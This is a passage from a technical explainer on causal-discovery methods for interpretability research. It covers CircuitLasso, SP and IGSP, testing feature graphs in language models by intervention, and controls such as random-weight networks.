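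Causal Concept Graphs are open to the same objection. Meherab and colleagues attribute their loop penalty to DAGMA, but they print the NOTEARS formula and combine it with squared error on the unscaled activations. The scale of an SAE feature is partly a convention, because doubling its activation and halving the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The direction of some arrows may therefore depend on how the SAE split the scale between activations and decoder directions. Refitting the graphs on standardised activations would show how many arrows change direction.

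The problem could be worse with features from several layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so readings from it tend to gain variance with depth unless the additions oppose what is already there. A least-squares method could then recover the order of the layers from the variances alone, which would look like a success but provide little evidence about which features influence which.

Standardising removes this clue but leaves others. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) shows that the share of a variable's variance that other variables explain also tends to rise along the causal order, and rescaling doesn't affect that share. Reisach and colleagues give a related rule for chains, which is to guess that correlations grow in the direction of the arrows. In simulated chains, this rule gets the direction right more often than chance, even on standardised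 data. For example, in M → D → N with weights and error variances of 1, the correlation is 0.71 for the first arrow and 0.82 for the second.

SP tests only whether each partial correlation is zero, so it ignores these patterns and leaves the whole chain undirected. This makes it somewhat less accurate on simulated benchmarks, but the patterns depend on how the simulation draws its weights, and nobody has shown that they occur in trained networks.

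### CircuitLasso on known circuits

CircuitLasso takes the order of the variables from the network's layers, so it avoids the problem of reading order from variance. Yin and colleagues also standardise the predictors so that the lasso's penalty doesn't favour those with a large scale.

They tested it on InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*. One can obtain a known circuit by compiling a short program directly into a transformer, but nearly all of the resulting weights are zero, which makes the network unrealistic. Gupta and colleagues instead train an ordinary-looking transformer to imitate the compiled one internally:

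- **Components in the circuit:** they run both networks on one input, replace a component's activation with its value on another input, and train the new network to give the same output as the compiled one.
- **Components outside the circuit:** they make the same kind of replacement in the new network alone and penalise any change in the output.

Training continues until both conditions hold on every validation example. The known circuits are still imperfect. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of replacing their values, some components outside the circuit affected the output. Zeroing can produce activations that never occur in the network's normal operation, so the effect may come more from the test than from a flaw in the circuit.

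Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with two other methods on 16 of these networks and a 17th that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, as in the earlier Mary and John example. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how replacing the value sent along an arrow would change the output. EAP-ig does the same but averages the gradients over several intermediate points. The team measured accuracy by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows one must add, remove or reverse to correct a graph.

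An SHD is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the circuit. The 16 circuits have between 2 and 8 arrows, averaging 3.3, and nine have only 2. The last row of the table gives the score for a graph with no arrows.

| Method | Average SHD, 17 tasks | Average SHD, 16 circuits | Missed arrows per circuit | False arrows per circuit | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 2.35 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 16 |
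| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | not given | not given | about 60 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 2.23 | 0.85 | 34 |
| No arrows | not given | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0 | 0 |

Linear CircuitLasso found about 43% of the arrows. It made about one fewer error per circuit than drawing no arrows would, though on three of the 16 circuits it made more. In the nine circuits with two arrows, it found one arrow in seven cases and neither in the other two. Yin and colleagues fairly describe the method as matching EAP-ig's accuracy in a third of the running time, but EAP-ig also found only half of the arrows.

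The averages also imply that the indirect-object task accounts for much of the total. CircuitLasso must have an SHD of about 16 on that task to raise its average from 2.35 to 3.16. EAP-ig likewise scores about 16 and plain EAP about 12, so plain EAP did best on the only circuit taken from a language task, despite doing worst on the small circuits. A single task is weak evidence, and gradient methods may be at a disadvantage on the other tasks, since Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their trained networks.

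Curved equations made little difference here. The nonlinear version of CircuitLasso made about 0.3 fewer errors per circuit than the linear version and took 3.7 times as long. Linear CircuitLasso drew few false arrows, and most of its errors were real arrows it missed. These networks therefore show no sign of the problem in the previous section's threshold example, where a linear fit was badly misleading. The penalty in linear CircuitLasso may have filtered out false arrows along with some real ones.

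The nodes in these circuits are attention heads and MLPs, which are much coarser than SAE features, and each network runs a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their evaluation because such small networks have too few features for a meaningful test. The results therefore don't show how accurately CircuitLasso connects features in a language model.

A small SHD can be misleading. *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, an online plan for running NOTEARS and PC on attention heads and MLPs, suggests that an SHD below 5 means observational data recovered the circuit. A graph with no arrows would meet that standard on 13 of the 16 circuits. The plan gives no results, and its PC script doesn't exist yet. Its example command uses 40 prompts, too few for a test at the 5% level to detect most partial correlations below about 0.3.

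InterpBench would suit a first trial of SP. One could hide the order of the layers, standardise the data and check whether SP recovers the known arrows. Since each component outputs a vector, this would require either an independence test for vectors or a way to reduce each output to one number.

### CircuitLasso on SAE features

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small. They used 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of examples from linguistics publications, each labeled as grammatical or not. They fitted one regression model from each layer to the next, and a classifier that predicts the label from the last layer's features.

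SP would test each arrow while controlling for every earlier feature. Here, a feature's equation includes only features from the previous layer, so the influence of a feature two layers back can show up as a false arrow from a previous-layer feature that correlates with it. Each pair of layers also has about a billion possible arrows, so with 8,551 sentences, the choice between similar predictors must depend heavily on the penalty.

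To read the result, Yin and colleagues started from features with large weights in the classifier and traced their strongest parents back through the layers. They found several kinds of link:

- **Persistence:** a feature for words ending in "-self" connects to similar features in every layer from 8 to 12. The residual stream carries information forward unchanged, so such links need not involve any computation.
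- **Narrowing:** a layer 11 feature responds only to "himself", while its parent in layer 10 also covers other words with "-self".
- **Reversed meaning:** an arrow runs from an eating feature in layer 8 to a hunger feature in layer 9, although people usually get hungry before they eat.
- **Spurious correlation:** an arrow runs from a hunger and thirst feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12.

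The reversed arrow could correctly describe the network's computation, because layer 8 runs before layer 9 regardless of what the concepts mean. It is odd only if read as a claim about people.

Yin and colleagues attribute the link from hunger to "-self" to biases in the data, since the two concepts often occur in the same sentence. One of their examples is "He said that himself was hungry." GPT-2 reads from left to right, so a feature that becomes active at "hungry" can't influence the "-self" feature at "himself", which comes earlier. This order is lost in the table because it contains averages over all the tokens of each sentence. A table with one row per token position would have made this mistake easier to avoid.

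The tree of features is also selective. Yin and colleagues chose its starting points and parents partly because people could interpret them. The classifier at its root predicts human labels with 72.8% accuracy on test sentences, compared with 69.1% for a version penalized so strongly that almost all its weights vanish. The tree is therefore better evidence of which words distinguish CoLA's training sentences than of how GPT-2 judges grammar, if GPT-2 judges it at all.

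Unlike Meherab and colleagues, they ran ablations in the language model. They removed features outside the circuit and found circuit faithfulness similar to that of SHIFT, a method that selects features by intervention. This tests the choice of features, but the arrows between them could be wrong even if the features are well chosen. They tested the arrows by setting single weights to zero in the fitted equations, which has the same flaw as the Causal Fidelity Score.

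They don't claim that the method is guaranteed to recover the true graph, and they advise against treating the weights on the arrows as causal effects. They see the weights as a way to rank dependencies for further study. That ranking may be more reliable than the network's nonlinearity would suggest, because activity is sparse and features that are rarely active together seldom interact.

### Features that influence later tokens

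The model by Song, Sun and colleagues describes how concepts in one layer follow each other through a text. It treats the activation vector at token t as a linear mixture of hidden features, x_t = A z_t, and gives each feature the equation

z_t = B_1 z_(t−1) + B_2 z_(t−2) + … + M z_t + e_t

The B matrices contain arrows from earlier tokens, and M contains arrows between features at the same token. Training adjusts the features and the arrows together, and penalizes reconstruction error, the size of the errors e_t and the total weight of the arrows.

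SP starts with known columns and searches for their order. Here the order within a token is fixed, at least in the conference version of the paper, where features can influence only higher-numbered ones. Training determines which concept gets which number.

Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for data that follow the model exactly. It assumes that:

- the errors are independent of each other and over time, and at most one of them is Gaussian;
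- the activation vector has at least as many numbers as there are features, and neither the mixture A nor the matrix for the longest delay loses information;
- influences die out over time instead of growing.

Under these assumptions, any two models that fit equally well have the same errors, apart from their order and sign. But their features can differ by any invertible mixture, so a column is not yet guaranteed to track one concept. To recover individual features, Song and colleagues add a condition on the same-token arrows. Every feature with outgoing arrows must influence at least one feature that no other feature influences, and the fit must use as few arrows as possible.

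The date chain M → D → N meets this condition because only M influences D and only D influences N, but the collider M → D ← N doesn't because M and N share their only child. A similar condition on the delayed arrows can be used instead, but the collider shows that the guarantee excludes some very simple graphs. An earlier version of the paper relied on a different theorem, and the conference version explains that one of that theorem's assumptions cannot hold in a linear model.

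The method scales well in simulations that follow the model. With 128 to 1,024 features and 50 million samples, the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. A nonlinear competitor ran out of memory above 200 features. Whether 0.9 is enough depends on the use. In the previous section's example of a misread feature, even a correlation of 0.97 produced a false arrow half the time with 1,000 rows.

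A second test used real activations from texts with known patterns, such as US court rulings that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". Song and colleagues found the strongest arrow between features specific to these texts and divided its weight by the standard deviation of all the weights. This ratio was 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML and 2.66 for email. For ordinary SAE features with a separate regression, it was between 0.54 and 0.94.

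This comparison favours sparse methods. If only one weight in a table of n weights is nonzero, its ratio to the standard deviation is about √n, however small the weight is. With 3,072 features, the score would be about 3,000. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the penalty, which pushes the other weights towards zero. The description of the baseline regression doesn't include this penalty.

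For ordinary text, Song and colleagues ran Pythia-160M on 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset. They trained their model on its activations and allowed delays of up to 20 tokens. Some of the arrows they highlight are:

| From | To | Timing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official words ("senate", "military") | Formal verbs ("deny", "order") | Later token | 0.99 |
| Nationalities ("Japanese") | Nouns that follow them ("brands") | Later token | 0.81 |
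| Partial legal citation | Fuller legal citation | Same token | 0.23 |
| HTML and other code markers | Code content | Same token | 0.16 |
| Month | Full date | Same token | 0.02 |

The arrow from month to full date is the closest real counterpart to M → D, and it is very weak. The guarantee doesn't apply to these examples because they use 3,072 features, while Pythia-160M has 768 numbers per token. Song and colleagues also tried 768 features, which would satisfy the guarantee's requirement on the number of features.

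The delayed arrows are stronger, but they could simply reflect the topic of the passage, which would be a missing common cause. Song and colleagues report that the link from nationalities to nouns has similar strength across the whole 20-token window. A link that came from grammar would probably be strongest at the next word or two. Because all the features come from one layer, even a correct delayed arrow would describe only the text.

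The paper includes steering experiments, in which the researchers change activations along a feature's direction. These test whether the features represent the right concepts, but not whether the graph's arrows are correct. Song, who covers this work in *Understanding Language Models 2*, doesn't treat the examples as a complete explanation of the model and recommends testing by intervention once the features are stable and the graph has been built.

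## Testing a proposed graph by intervening on the network

Nobody knows the true graph for the features of a real language model, so we can't count a proposed graph's errors as Yin and colleagues did on InterpBench. But anyone with the network's weights can rerun it on the same prompt with one feature changed, a clean experiment of a kind that economists and biologists can rarely run. If the graph has an arrow from feature M to feature D, changing M should change D.

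### The procedure

The test applies to computational arrows. It reruns the language model itself, unlike the Causal Fidelity Score, which only recomputes the fitted equations.

1. Set some prompts aside before choosing features, labels or penalties, and use only these prompts for the test.
2. Run the network on a held-out prompt and record every feature in the table.
3. Run it again, and move the source feature to a value that it takes on another held-out prompt. For an SAE feature, this means adding the difference times the feature's decoder direction to the activation vector. The SAE's reconstruction error stays in place.
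4. Let the later layers run and read the target feature again. Its change is the total effect.
5. Repeat the edit, but reset the features between source and target to their recorded values as the network reaches them. The change that remains in the target is the direct effect.

An arrow in SP's graph is a claim about a direct effect, and total effects can be misleading in both directions:

| True graph | Total effect on N of raising M by 1 | Effect with D held fixed |
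|---|---|---|
| M → D → N | 1 | 0 |
| The same chain plus a cancelling arrow M → N | 0 | −1 |
| M → D ← N | 0 | 0 |

Resetting every table feature in the layers between source and target keeps the test from reporting the wrong missing arrow. Suppose the test held fixed only the target's other parents in the proposed graph, and that graph lacked the arrow D → N. D could then change, and N would respond to M through D. The test would report a missing arrow from M to N when the missing arrow is D → N.

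If a target SAE feature is below its threshold, its activation is zero before and after a small edit, so it's better to compare its values before the threshold is applied. The source also has to be active on some of the test prompts. Marks and colleagues found that early-layer features often respond to specific tokens. These tokens differed between their training and test prompts, so they evaluated only the later two thirds of each circuit.

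Rerunning a network adds no random noise, so editing a source feature leaves any target it can't reach exactly the same. However, nearly every later feature will change slightly, because the layers pass everything through one shared vector. The researcher therefore has to decide how large a change counts. One option is to make control edits of the same length in random directions and choose a cutoff that only 1% of the resulting changes exceed.

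Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which quantity a study estimates, which edits it allows and which explanations those edits can't distinguish. A confirmed arrow means that the kind of edit tested changes the target on prompts like those tested. The effect may vary between prompts, so it helps to report both the average change and the share of prompts on which the target changed.

### An invented example

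Suppose a table has 80 features, five from each of 16 layers. There are 3,000 pairs of features from different layers, and the proposed graph has arrows for 60 of them. The other 2,940 pairs are predicted non-arrows.

A researcher tests all 60 arrows and finds a direct effect for 45, which is a precision of 75%. The researcher also tests a random sample of 200 non-arrows and finds a direct effect for 10 of them, or 5%. If the same share holds for all 2,940, the graph misses about 147 arrows, and its recall is

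45 / (45 + 147) = 23%

Testing only the arrows would not have revealed this. The graph has 49 times as many non-arrows as arrows, so even a low rate of effects among the non-arrows means that it misses most of the real arrows.

The recall is much less certain than the precision. Finding 10 effects in 200 tests is compatible with a true rate between about 2.7% and 9%, so the recall could be anywhere from 15% to 36%. The recall estimate also depends on how many unrelated pairs pass the cutoff by accident. If 1% do, about 28 of the 147 effects are false and the recall rises to 27%. If 5% do, chance alone could explain all the effects among the non-arrows.

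A precision of 75% also needs a baseline for comparison. About 192 of the 3,000 pairs have a direct effect, so 60 arrows drawn at random would have a precision of about 6.4%. The 60 most strongly correlated pairs are a harder baseline to beat. If 40 of those passed, a precision of 67%, SP would have added little to the correlations.

The graph could also look good because it favours neighbouring layers, where effects may be more common. To check this, one can compare the arrows with non-arrows that span the same numbers of layers. But this matched sample gives the wrong recall unless one weights it. Suppose 35 of the 60 arrows join neighbouring layers, and effects occur in 20% of the 340 non-arrows between neighbouring layers and in 3% of the other 2,600. That makes about 146 missed arrows. The matched sample would show effects in about 13% of pairs. Applying that rate to all 2,940 non-arrows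 would give about 380 missed arrows and a recall of only 11%.

### Edits that change more than one feature

An SAE has more features than the activation vector has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Suppose M's direction overlaps by 0.3 with that of another feature P in the same layer, and P influences D with a weight of 2 while M doesn't influence D. Raising M by 1 then affects later layers as if P had also risen by 0.3, so D rises by 0.6 and the test would wrongly confirm an arrow from M to D.

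One can correct the edit when only a few features overlap. Adding (v_M − 0.3 v_P) / 0.91, where v_M and v_P are the two directions, raises the reading along v_M by 1 and leaves the reading along v_P unchanged. This edit is only 5% longer than the original. But the correction can't work for a whole dictionary, because 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions have a typical overlap of at least 0.02 however one arranges them.

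In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) reduce the overlaps during training. They prove an upper limit on how far an edit's effect can differ from the effect of a perfectly isolated edit. Part of this limit is proportional to the average squared overlap times the square of the edit's size, so doubling the size quadruples that part.

Researchers added a penalty on overlaps to an SAE with 65,536 features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, then adapted the language model to the new SAE. They found 12 features for men's first names and swapped one for another in 30 maths problems, which gave 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

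The evidence that the edits left other features alone is weaker. Miller and colleagues compared which features the model used with and without the swap, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The score was 0.214 with the strictest penalty and 0.222 with no penalty, but the two milder penalties did worse than both, at 0.254 and 0.235. The method also changes the language model, so a graph tested this way describes the adapted model rather than the original.

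The size of an edit is another problem. Miller and colleagues tried values from 10 to 500 for the inserted feature and chose 200 because it removed the old name well. That is reasonable for steering a model, but a test of an arrow in the graph should use values that the feature takes on ordinary prompts, because larger edits can activate backup components that are normally inactive. Even ordinary values can produce an unusual combination when one changes the source and holds a dozen other features fixed, so it helps to check whether an effect persists when the edit is half as large.

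Interventions can miss real effects. Self-repair can restore the target before it is measured, or two routes can each be enough to produce the same result. Suppose that A and B both copy an input, and Y is active if either of them is. Switching off only A or only B doesn't change Y. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a small network with two such routes. Circuit faithfulness can't determine which route is the explanation, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because the two are symmetric. Interventions on single components do identify the explanation. In the example with A and B, switching A on when the input is off activates Y, so a test should raise features as well as lower them.

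### Checks that need no intervention

*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing an algorithm's assumptions by refitting the graph on different subsets of the variables. If the assumptions hold for every subset and there are enough data, the resulting graphs must be consistent with one another. Refitting on random samples of rows doesn't reveal violated assumptions.

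The cancelling example can illustrate this. In it, D = M + e_D and N = D − M + e_N, so M and N are independent. Now add a feature K that influences only N, with a weight of 1:

- On M, D and N, SP returns M → D ← N, with an arrow from N to D.
- On K, D and N, it returns D → N ← K, with an arrow from D to N.
- On all four features, it finds two equivalence classes with four arrows each, one of them correct.

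The first two graphs contradict each other, which reveals the problem without any intervention. More rows wouldn't have helped, because M and N really are independent in the data.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that sorts variables by a simple rule, connects all of them and allows a hidden cause for every pair. Its graphs never conflict, but they also predict no effects. A failure means that one shouldn't trust the algorithm on these data, but it doesn't prove that the full graph is wrong. For SP, a subset can also fail because it leaves out a common cause that the full table contains. Still, in Faller and colleagues' experiments, graphs with more errors tended to have more conflict, so the check could help in choosing between algorithms or penalties.

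Another check is whether the graph fits the data better than the same graph with its labels shuffled. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) count how many of the independences implied by a graph fail to hold in the data. They then randomly reassign the variables to the graph's nodes many times, counting the failures each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the original.

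Even good graphs imply some independences that fail in the data, so the test compares each graph with shuffled versions of itself. In a dataset on cars' fuel consumption, half of the independences implied by the accepted graph failed, yet it did significantly better than its shuffled versions. On protein measurements, the graphs inferred by NOTEARS and another algorithm, CAM, did not do significantly better than theirs. The test took just under an hour with 200 variables and 100 shuffles.

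Some graphs are too small or too dense for this test. For example, shuffling the labels of M → D ← N gives the same graph a third of the time, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.33. Eulig and colleagues therefore calculate how often shuffling produces an equivalent graph, and treat the graph as untestable if this happens too often.

They also warn against using the test on graphs from algorithms that relied on the same independences. This warning applies fully to SP, which omits an arrow only after finding an independence. If every combination of values is possible, these independences imply all the others in the graph. In the cancelling example, the false collider implies only that M and N are independent, which is exactly true in the data. The test is more useful for a graph that someone derived from the network's weights, or for checking whether SP's graph still fits a different type of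 prompt.

### The same pipeline on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should repeat their whole analysis on a network with random weights, and take the original result seriously only if it is clearly better than the result from the random network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

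If B random networks go through the analysis, the p-value is

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to probes, simple models that try to read a property from activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from the token embeddings alone with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this only to 0.38, though the trained model was clearly better by its final layers. Much of what a probe finds is already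 present in the words and survives random layers.

SP would have the same problem. Features in a random network still depend on each other because the words in the input do, so SP would draw arrows between them. Interventions might even confirm some of these arrows, because random weights also carry influence from layer to layer. Counting arrows, or even confirmed arrows, is therefore a poor way to make this comparison. A better score for testing whether training produced a sensible mechanism is the share of confirmed arrows that join related concepts, as judged by someone who doesn't know which network the graph came from.

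The choice of control also depends on the claim. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers tests whether the graph reflects more than the words themselves. If the graph uses SAE features rather than neurons, each control requires training its own SAE, so 20 controls mean training 21 SAEs instead of one.

### Feeding interventions back into the search

Interventions can also help SP choose between orderings. IGSP, which Wang, Solus and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Permutation-based Causal Inference Algorithms with Interventions*, extends greedy SP by using interventions to choose which covered arrows to reverse:

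- It doesn't reverse an arrow from A to B if the two are still dependent when someone sets A to random values.
- It first reverses arrows that the interventions contradict. An arrow from A to B is suspect if setting A leaves the two independent, or if they remain dependent when someone sets B. If both experiments exist, both results must count against the arrow.

Suppose the true graph is M → D → N and the search has reached the equivalent graph M ← D ← N. Without interventions, nothing favors the true graph over this one, so the search doesn't move. If a researcher sets M and finds that D changes, IGSP can reverse N → D and then D → M, which gives the true graph. The table shows what each experiment would determine.

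| Feature set | Features that change | Graphs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | M → D → N, M ← D → N, M ← D ← N |
| N | None | M → D → N, M ← D → N |
| D | N | M → D → N |
| M | D and N | M → D → N |

Setting a feature's value cuts it off from its usual causes, whereas adding 1 to it does not. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018) proved in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* that both kinds of edit narrow the equivalence class of graphs equally, provided that unedited data are available. Their proof adds a node for the edit, with an arrow into the edited feature. When M is edited, it is a collider between the edit node and D if D influences M, but not if M influences D, so the data can distinguish the two directions.

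How much interventions can narrow down the candidate graphs depends on the size of the Markov equivalence class. *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models* (2019) reports that for large random graphs in which half of all pairs have an arrow, the average logarithm of the class size is at most about 3.5. If the logarithm is natural, this corresponds to a typical class of 33 graphs or fewer. Sparse graphs can have much larger classes. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) reports that the expected class size grows exponentially with the number of variables when the average number of neighbours stays bounded. For example, 64 features that form 32 separate pairs have 2³², or about 4 billion, equivalent graphs. Intervening on one feature in each pair would reduce these to a single graph.

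If one can set every feature, the order follows almost directly. In *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024) score each ordering by how well it places features before the ones they change. They prove that the highest-scoring ordering is correct if setting a feature measurably changes exactly the features downstream of it in the graph. The cancelling example breaks this condition, because setting M doesn't change N. The order still comes out right, because setting M changes D and setting D changes N.

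If there is an arrow from A to B, experiments that set only some features still order the two correctly when at least one of those features is A, B, or another cause of B that isn't a cause of A. In the chain M → D → N, if each feature is set with probability one half, the average number of arrows in the wrong order is at most 0.5.

Edits to SAE features may also affect unintended targets. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) extends IGSP to handle this by estimating the targets of each edit together with the graph. The extended method can detect when an edit to M also changes P, but only if P is in the table.

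IGSP's guarantee requires distributional faithfulness in the original data and after every intervention, so IGSP gives up SP's main advantage, which is that it can work without faithfulness. Like any search over orderings, IGSP is useful only when the layers don't already determine the order. If a column merges a concept across several layers, the researcher has to edit the feature at each of those layers. Experiments used to choose the graph can't also test it, so the researcher has to keep some out of the search.

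### Intervening from the start

When the layers give the order, a researcher could skip SP and measure every arrow directly. This doesn't require a separate rerun for each arrow, because one rerun can test a source against all later features. At each later layer, the researcher records how much the table's features have changed, resets them to their original values and lets the network continue. Because of these resets, every recorded change is a direct effect of the source.

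In the invented table, 75 of the 80 features have later features they could influence. Testing all 3,000 pairs on 100 prompts takes 100 ordinary runs and 7,500 reruns. Filling a 10,000-row table for SP would take 10,000 runs, and SP's graph would still need testing. SP therefore saves no work for a fixed text and a few dozen features from known layers.

Applying the same procedure to whole dictionaries would take far more reruns. GPT-2 small has about 360,000 SAE features in its first 11 layers if each layer has 32,768, so 100 prompts would require 36 million reruns. Marks and colleagues avoid these reruns by using gradients. For each pair of singular and plural inputs, they use two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate how much each feature affects the model's choice of verb. They discard features with small effects and estimate the arrows between the remaining features in a similar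 way.

The estimates are accurate for most features, but they understate the effects of some early ones. Marks and colleagues therefore average gradients over ten steps between the two inputs, which takes more compute, especially in deep networks. On held-out prompts, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, and about 500 did so for Gemma 2 2B. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, which tests the choice of features but not each arrow, so the procedure above would be a useful addition here too.

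Their method also needs a particular output to explain. It drops features that don't affect that output, even if they strongly influence each other. SP needs no such target, and one table can suggest arrows for many behaviours.

An observational graph can help when interventions take a lot of work or are impossible. A researcher may have stored activations but no access to the model. If the model writes its own text, each edit requires generating a whole new passage, and testing a textual arrow may require people to rewrite passages. When the order of the features is unknown, nobody knows which features to reset along the way, so each direct effect needs its own test. The invented graph has a precision of 75%, so testing its 60 proposed arrows would find 45 real ones. Testing pairs at random would take about 700 tests to find as many. The graph would still miss the other 147 real arrows.
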